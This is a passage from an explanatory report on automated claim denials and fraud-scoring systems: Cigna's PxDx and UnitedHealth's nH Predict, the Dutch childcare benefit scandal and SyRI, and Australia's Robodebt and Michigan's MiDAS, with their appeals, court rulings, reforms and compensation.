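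Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it is wrong to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica could not determine what share of claims processed through PxDx are paid, which makes the list's accuracy hard to judge but does not affect the evidence about how little time the doctors spent on refusals. The doctors had the formal power to override the software, but at that pace they had almost no way to know when they should.

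### Why appeals gave no warning

Few patients appeal refusals, so insurers may not be pushed to correct the rule if many refusals are wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes two reports by the health department's inspector general, which give the rates needed to work out what happens to 10,000 requests for each kind of facility.

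| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 1,200 (12%) | 5,400 (54%) | 6,500 (65%) |
| Appealed | 216 (18%) | 1,674 (31%) | 2,340 (36%) |
| Approved after appeal | 205 (95%) | 720 (43%) | 842 (36%) |
| Refusals that stand | 995 | 4,680 | 5,658 |

If patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of refusals that stand is

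1 − *a* × *r*

For nursing facilities, the share of refusals that stand is 1 − 0.18 × 0.95, or about 83%. Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of PxDx refusals, so 95% would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

A nursing-facility stay cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023. At that price, the 995 refusals that stand would save an insurer up to $15.9 million. The actual saving is smaller because the insurer may pay for care at home instead. But when an appeal succeeds, the insurer pays for little beyond paperwork and the stay it should have covered anyway. An insurer can therefore save money by refusing care even if it loses nearly every appeal.

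The 95% success rate is not the error rate for all refusals. If the 984 patients who did not appeal had equally good cases, about 935 would have won. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that insurers may reverse a refusal to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, whose disagreement can lower a plan's public quality rating. So the number of wrong refusals is unknown, and insurers have little reason to measure it.

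The same caution applies to the claim, common in coverage of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the figure comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That is far below the inspector general's 18%, though the two figures may cover different groups and kinds of refusal.

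Patients have practical reasons not to appeal. A frail person may need a bed within days, and the inspector general found that an initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. When a plan stops covering a nursing-facility stay, the patient gets a notice, but a detailed explanation only after appealing. Many people pay a PxDx bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal.

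In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases that patients were likely to appeal. They said the aim was to make the right decision earlier. The Senate subcommittee suspected that they were focusing on likely appeals rather than on wrongful refusals in general. If an insurer corrected only the wrongful refusals it expected patients to appeal, fewer of its decisions would be overturned on appeal, but its other wrongful refusals would stand.

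### What the courts have decided

Families of UnitedHealthcare members sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to end or refuse coverage without reasonable standards. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit" and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

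In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, both of which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The case may therefore depend on how much a doctor must do before a decision counts as the doctor's own, rather than on whether each patient needed more care.

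In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's design, purpose and oversight, and on how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend post-acute care. The documents could confirm or undermine STAT's account of the targets. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. The order did not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage.

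In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed the request, and the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the company had known for months that they wanted compensation for overpaying for their insurance. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after it began.

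Humana and Cigna were also still defending class actions in September 2026, according to Potter. The Cigna plaintiffs allege that PxDx breaks a California rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist.

### Rules about who must decide

Medicare has responded by requiring insurers to assess each patient individually. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that care is medically necessary. They may apply their own criteria only where traditional Medicare's are incomplete. A February 2024 memo from the Medicare agency allows plans to use AI to help predict a length of stay, but requires them to base decisions on the patient's circumstances.

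The Senate subcommittee objected that the memo does not explain how to stop the prediction from influencing whoever makes that assessment. The agency had also declined to make insurers report which software they used in a decision, because it thought the work would outweigh the benefit. It is now testing the collection of refusal rates by type of service and expects to require insurers to report them from 2027. Those figures would show a pattern like UnitedHealthcare's, in which refusals for one kind of care rise sharply while the overall rate stays flat.

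California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny coverage on medical grounds. It also requires AI tools to take account of the patient's own medical history. The second requirement matters more for a system like PxDx, because a doctor already signed every refusal. Neither requirement sets a minimum review time or stops employers from punishing staff who depart from an algorithm's estimate. The law has limited effect on Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state rules for them.

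The federal government has begun to bring AI-assisted prior authorization into traditional Medicare, which had rarely used prior authorization. Traditional Medicare carried out fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million. The Medicare agency announced in 2025 that its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model would run for six years from January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The announced design covers a short list of services that the agency considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulator implants. Under this design, technology companies screen requests with AI, but only a clinician can refuse one. Providers who do not request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays them.

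The agency pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. Traditional Medicare has no insurer that profits from a refusal, but this arrangement gives its contractors a similar incentive. The adjustment for quality could counter that incentive if the agency checks a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If the agency relies mainly on appeals, it will miss most of the mistakes, as the figures for nursing facilities show.

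## Fraud-risk scoring of benefit claimants in the Netherlands

In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority's new fraud checks on childcare benefit had to recover enough money to pay for themselves. The companies that screen treatment requests for traditional Medicare have a similar incentive, because they earn a share of the spending they prevent. Dutch officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned. The self-learning algorithm at the center of many accounts of the scandal influenced which families officials investigated, but the size of the debts came from a repayment rule that predated it.

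### The demand for tougher checks

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the benefit covers up to 96% of childcare costs for a low-income household and a third for a high-income one. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later. Parents get the money when they need it, but honest parents can have to repay some of it, and fraudsters can collect before anyone checks.

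Benefit fraud had been a political issue since the 1980s, and governments tightened enforcement from 2011 onward. In 2013 a television report showed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and leave with the money, which increased the pressure on ministers. In December of that year the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, argued that ministers were exaggerating fraud. He noted that fraud accounted for only 0.0001% of spending on the basic pension. This figure was weak evidence about fraud in childcare benefit, which is easier to claim falsely, but ministers had no good estimate of their own to justify such severe measures.

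### The risk-classification model

The tax authority began using its risk-classification model in 2013. The fullest official description is in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister. A self-learning algorithm used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate the risk that an application contained an error, though most errors are not fraud. The algorithm then selected high-risk applications for staff to check by hand.

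From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being non-Dutch raised the chance of selection when other indicators were also present. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, but the tax authority kept their other nationality on file until June 2020. Investigators also looked up nationality when they searched for organized fraud.

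The authority had added the indicator because of what staff found in earlier checks, but such findings can be misleading if one group is checked more than another. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch parents each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% in each group contain errors. If inspectors check 300 non-Dutch applications and 100 Dutch ones, they will find about 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Anyone who counts only the errors found will conclude that non-Dutch parents make three times as many. The minister later conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

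According to Amnesty International, officials saw a family's score but not the information behind it, so they could not tell why the model had selected the family. Selection also stopped the family's payments immediately, so a false alarm could cut off childcare money before anyone had looked at the case.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analyzed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Nationality was probably not the only cause, since the data protection authority established its use in the model only from March 2016. Other indicators or officials' own choices could have had the same effect.

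The institute has also ruled on individual complaints. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a progress report on compensation, counts 31 rulings. The institute found indirect discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

Officials asked selected parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, or a parent had paid their own share of the costs late or only in part, the tax authority could demand all the benefit back and stop future payments.

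The table shows how this rule would affect two invented families who each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year and leave €180 of their own share unpaid.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit for the year | €11,520 | €4,000 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,000 |
| Repayment in proportion to the missing €180 | €173 | €60 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €11,520 | €4,000 |

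The low-income family owes nearly three times as much as the high-income family for the same mistake, and 67 times what it would owe under a proportional rule. The tax authority could also reclaim several years of benefits at once.

A second rule made these debts harder to pay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Parents with that finding on record could not repay in installments. Amnesty International reports that the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Families lost homes and jobs, and some went bankrupt. A fixed threshold that anyone could have understood may have harmed these families as much as the self-learning model did.

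### What the model did and did not cause

The all-or-nothing rule harmed families before the model existed. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she pay back her childcare benefit from 2008 onward. Later, a special anti-fraud team investigated whole groups of parents, whatever their own risk scores, because they used the same childcare agency and it was under suspicion.

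The compensation rules also suggest how much of the harm came from officials' conduct. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July 2026 letter to parliament, assessors look for five signs that officials were biased against a parent:

1. They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
2. They demanded too many documents.
3. They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
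4. They did not ask again when information was missing.
5. They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five concern what officials did, and none requires a high risk score. The letter also points out that a parent's case often has no single cause.

Judges could have softened the repayment rule, but the highest court for benefit disputes, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, accepted for years that the law left no room for a partial benefit. In October 2019 it reversed this position and allowed proportional repayment, although parliament had not changed the law. The rule's severity had therefore come partly from the court's own interpretation.

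If the tax authority had chosen families at random, immigrant families would not have faced extra checks because of their scores, but each family caught out by a missing signature would still have faced just as large a debt. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents actually owed, far fewer families would have faced ruinous debts, but biased selection would still have led to unfair checks and suspended payments.

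### The warnings

Between 2013 and 2017, several people and public bodies warned about the treatment of benefit claimants.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | The National Ombudsman argued that ministers were exaggerating benefit fraud | Ministers kept the strict approach |
| May 2016 to June 2017 | Four public bodies, including the Ombudsman and the Court of Audit, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble | Ministers took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem |
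| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised it to compensate a group of parents whom it had treated improperly | Managers did not follow her advice |
| April 2017 | The data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office might be using dual nationality | The office used nationality in the model for another 18 months |
| August 2017 | The Ombudsman reported that the office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness | The office did not compensate families until an official committee recommended it in late 2019 |

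The data protection authority was also slow, taking more than three years to publish its findings. By then, the model had stopped using nationality 21 months earlier. Outsiders such as journalists, members of parliament and parents could not check the model sooner because they could not get useful information about how it worked.

Managers and ministers also had little reason to act on warnings, because their fraud checks looked successful as long as they recovered money, whether or not the parents had owed it.

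### Resignation, fines and the 2024 inquiry

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the benefits office had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The Dutch government later recalled that the cabinet had described its reaction as a "deep feeling of shame". Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next cabinet.

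The data protection authority fined the finance minister twice. In December 2021 it announced a fine of €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. In April 2022 it added €3.7 million for the Fraud Signaling Facility, a blacklist that the tax authority had kept without a legal basis. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), the law firm Holla's timeline of privacy fines, lists these dates and sums. Between 2013 and 2020, tax authority staff used the blacklist to record suspicions, some of them inaccurate, about more than 244,000 people. They consulted it when assessing tax returns and benefit applications and when designing risk models, so one official's unproven suspicion could influence later decisions elsewhere in the tax authority. Taxpayers paid for both fines, which were small compared with the compensation.

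A broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") on February 26, 2024. It concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed people whom the state accused of fraud. In *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, the member of parliament Stultiens (2024) cited its conclusion that another such scandal could happen tomorrow and asked why reform was taking so long. The cabinet gave its full response in December 2024, more than nine months after the report (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2024).

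### Compensation in 2026

Repairing the harm was much harder than removing nationality from the model. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation, and the finance ministry had recognized 43,753 of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. These basic payments came to more than €1.7 billion, according to records of the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The total budget was €11.3 billion, which also covers victims' debts, further damages, support for children and former partners, and almost 1,900 full-time-equivalent staff. By October 2026 the expected cost was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

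The flat minimum was supposed to get money to families quickly, but it created another dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims (summarized in Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in the assessments. It also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

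Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit was stopped because the tax authority said they had not answered its letters. Assessors could treat such a parent as a victim if the authority could not prove that it had sent the letters. Government auditors later judged a database of sent and received mail to be reliable.

Palmen, whose advice managers had rejected in 2017, is now the minister responsible for compensation. She called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, because the database shows only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to reassess parents already recognized as victims, since that would cause them distress and delay. Her reasons are understandable, but without a reassessment nobody can establish the true number.

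Many victims are still waiting for further damages, such as compensation for lost income or illness. The ministry had received more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and expected about 26,000. In July, about 7,250 were with SGH, a foundation that estimates each parent's losses from their own account of what happened. SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At that rate, it would need two years to finish the cases it had in July, even if it received no new ones. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but is likely to miss that deadline, and each extra year would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

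### SyRI and the court in The Hague

While the tax authority was scoring parents, another part of the government was searching for fraud across many agencies' records. System Risk Indication (SyRI), introduced in 2014, allowed municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies to combine their records on the residents of a chosen area. It worked in four steps.

1. The agencies agreed on a project and supplied their data, which could cover work, taxes, property, housing, education, debts and benefits.
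2. An intermediary replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a secret risk model. A match might be someone who claimed benefits as a single person at an address where another adult was registered.
3. The intermediary restored the names of the people who matched and sent their records to analysts at the social affairs ministry.
4. The analysts decided whom to report to the agencies for possible investigation.

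In 2014 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, warned that the list of permitted data was so broad that it excluded almost nothing, but the government still introduced the system.

*Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (Jacobson, 2020) reported that privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens sued. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief that warned of threats to the rights of the poorest people, according to the American Society of International Law.

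On February 5, 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court accepted that the state had a good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do so. But the government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it, and it did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The court therefore could not check whether the model was sound or discriminatory, and the people affected could not defend themselves. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* notes that the risk of discrimination was greater because agencies used SyRI in so-called problem neighborhoods.

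The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The plaintiffs did not have to show that a score had ruined anyone, because they challenged the law behind the system. In most childcare cases, by contrast, judges reviewed one family's repayment demand at a time and had no reason to examine how the tax authority had selected the family. The SyRI ruling did not forbid agencies to link data under a law with better safeguards, so a similar system could return.

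### Student grants and Rotterdam

The ruling also did not stop agencies from using risk profiles on their own data. From 2012 until 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really did. It gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. Inspectors then visited some of their homes, and the agency could reclaim the grant and add a fine.

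The profile did not include nationality or ethnicity, but students with a migration background more often had the traits that raised the score, so the agency checked them more often. Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. The education minister apologized in March 2024, and that November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also judged the system discriminatory. If agencies had learned from the childcare scandal only to leave out nationality, they would have missed this problem.

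Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model in 2017 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The model used 315 variables about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions, and was trained on the results of earlier investigations. The city's auditors warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and Rotterdam stopped using it that year.

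In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of Rotterdam's model, which they had obtained along with its training data. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Rotterdam had acted on a warning much faster than the tax authority, and it could stop using the model because its staff still knew how to select and investigate cases without it. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer tool, Smart Check, and abandoned it after a pilot.

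### The algorithm register and current checks

Amnesty International called in 2021 for a public register of government algorithms, and the Dutch government opened one in December 2022. Anyone can search it to learn which algorithms an agency has listed, what they do and what data they use. That is more than parents could find out about the childcare model. But no law required agencies to list their systems. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 national government organizations in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems and found only 5% of them in the register. The register also does not notify people when an algorithm has selected them, or give them a way to challenge the result.

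The tax authority had still not fully checked its selection tools. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) reports on the data protection authority's investigation of a tax authority database called the Risk Analysis Model and six similar systems. Despite its name, the Risk Analysis Model was a broad store of personal and business records that staff could search and export. The records included first and second nationalities.

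In August 2025 the data protection authority urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools against European rules on automated decisions and the ban on discrimination (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). The tax authority delivered the plan by the December deadline (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026)), almost five years after the cabinet resigned. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*).

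## Automated debts and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

Australia and the American state of Michigan let software turn mismatched records into debts or findings of fraud, usually without anyone looking at the case, whereas officials in the Dutch childcare scandal had to check by hand the applications that an algorithm selected. Through the system that became known as Robodebt, Australia unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, as the federal judge Beach recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Michigan used a system that led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

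Robodebt applied fixed arithmetic to past income. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a system of business rules" and extremely rigid, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Its failure shows what can happen when an agency lets a rule make the decision and removes the staff who might have caught the mistakes. Because the scheme made no predictions, its failure is not evidence about the accuracy of risk scores.

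### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earn in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office held employers' reports of each worker's pay, often as a single total for the year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

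Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
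| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | She made no claim | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

Mia's A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. Although she owes nothing, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200. A 10% penalty raises it to A$5,720.

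Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or occasional work. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge wrote that the problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

Whether Mia got a false debt could depend on how precisely her employer reported her dates of work. The system often averaged earnings over the period the employer reported, and employers only had to report the financial year. With exact dates, the system would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight Mia worked and nothing to the rest, and would not have produced a debt. But exact dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

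The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), describes how staff picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the figure matched their earnings.

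Data matching had been a way to choose whom to investigate. Under Robodebt, an unexplained mismatch was treated as proof of a debt, which is a serious case of a tool being used beyond its original purpose.

### The reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a recipient owed money. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. The first letter asked them to go online and explain the difference between the tax office's income figure and the one they had reported. If they did not reply, or the department did not accept their evidence, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

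Evidence was often hard to find. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department had legal powers to get the records from employers itself. In the test case that later helped end the scheme, Victoria Legal Aid argued that officials could have asked its client's employer before raising the debt but had not.

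The department also made itself hard to reach. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website. The department sent the letters to the addresses on file, which could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages.

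Even people who replied could have their income averaged. Someone like Mia might log on, see the correct total for the year and confirm it, without being warned that the system would then spread it evenly over fortnights, including those when she had no job. The Royal Commission found that by January 27, 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

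The government collected the money by reducing people's current benefits, seizing their tax refunds and hiring debt collectors. The 10% penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, but no official seems to have considered whether an average could prove that.

The budget plan depended on these features. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt, and the savings required keeping staff out of the process. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, starting as many cases each week as it had previously reviewed in a year. Information Age's *Shameful robodebt findings laid bare* also makes this comparison.

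Officials had assumed that the hundreds of thousands of mismatches left over from earlier years would produce debts on a similar scale. But a mismatch did not always mean an overpayment, and the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions.

### The legal warnings

The first clear warning came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A policy adviser there added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. A February 2015 memo told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it and asked officials to develop the plan, including the necessary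 legal changes.

By March 3, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25. Parliament therefore never voted on whether to allow averaging. The Royal Commission thought that a bill to change past entitlements would have met strong opposition.

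Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

The next warning came publicly in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The main body representing community services wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced errors. The department paused the system in January to make improvements and then resumed it, which shows that officials could stop the software when they chose. They kept using it because they wanted the savings and had publicly defended the scheme.

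The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry that month. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that the government could use averages "as a last resort", although its author cited no statute or court ruling. When he asked for earlier advice, officials also handed over the 2014 opinion. They told him it no longer applied because the plan had since changed to let people correct the figures, but the plan had always allowed this.

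In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme met legal requirements, and for the next two years ministers cited his report to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. The Ombudsman had relied on the word of the officials he was investigating, so his independent review made the scheme harder to challenge.

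### Tribunal defeats and the 2019 cases

Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn decisions by federal agencies. Several tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government could appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level to settle the point.

When the tribunal ruled that a person's debt was unlawful, the department did not appeal. It corrected that debt and went on averaging everyone else's income, so the rulings changed almost nothing for other people. An appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk, while accepting a ruling meant giving up only one debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the public had little chance of noticing the pattern.

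One ruling did prompt Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. The firm advised in a draft in August 2018 that the law did not permit averaging. Officials never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court, where a ruling would be harder to ignore. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that an average could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

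The government conceded the other case, Deanna Amato's, shortly before the hearing, according to The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. It accepted that her debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful. The court made its orders on November 27, 2019. Eight days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

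### Refunds, the Royal Commission and a second settlement

On the day of that announcement, recipients filed a class action on behalf of everyone affected. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and that November it agreed to pay a further A$112 million.

The judge who approved the agreement in June 2021 called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

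In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. In July 2023 it concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Some of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed how warnings had disappeared. It called on agencies to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals and to record their reasons for leaving advice in draft. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on benefits.

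In 2024 two recipients used the new documents to try to reopen the settlement so they could argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. He thought the case against the officials was strongest for the period after the start of 2017, when the problems were widely known. But the court never held a trial on the question, and the government settled without admitting liability, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains.

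Of the new money, A$475 million is for compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People whose money the government wrongly took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or seek an individual assessment by supplying evidence of greater losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

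Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individual payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The company that helped fund the lawsuit had asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation. Beach allowed it A$35 million, and it took the dispute to an appeals court in August, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

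### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt added a penalty to an alleged overpayment, but the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further and found people guilty of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013, at a cost of about $50 million, to cut fraud, raise revenue and work more efficiently. The agency was also cutting staff around that time, which left fewer people to notice mistakes or answer questions.

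Fraud requires intent, and the people accused received a formal finding of "intentional misrepresentation", according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. But a mismatch between two records cannot show whether someone lied, made a mistake or was right. Claimants who sued alleged that MiDAS sent them online questionnaires about mismatches and treated a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. They also alleged that it spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so some cases dated back to 2007.

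The system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. The state reviewed more than 20,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to findings that no person had checked, so it may not hold for all the cases.

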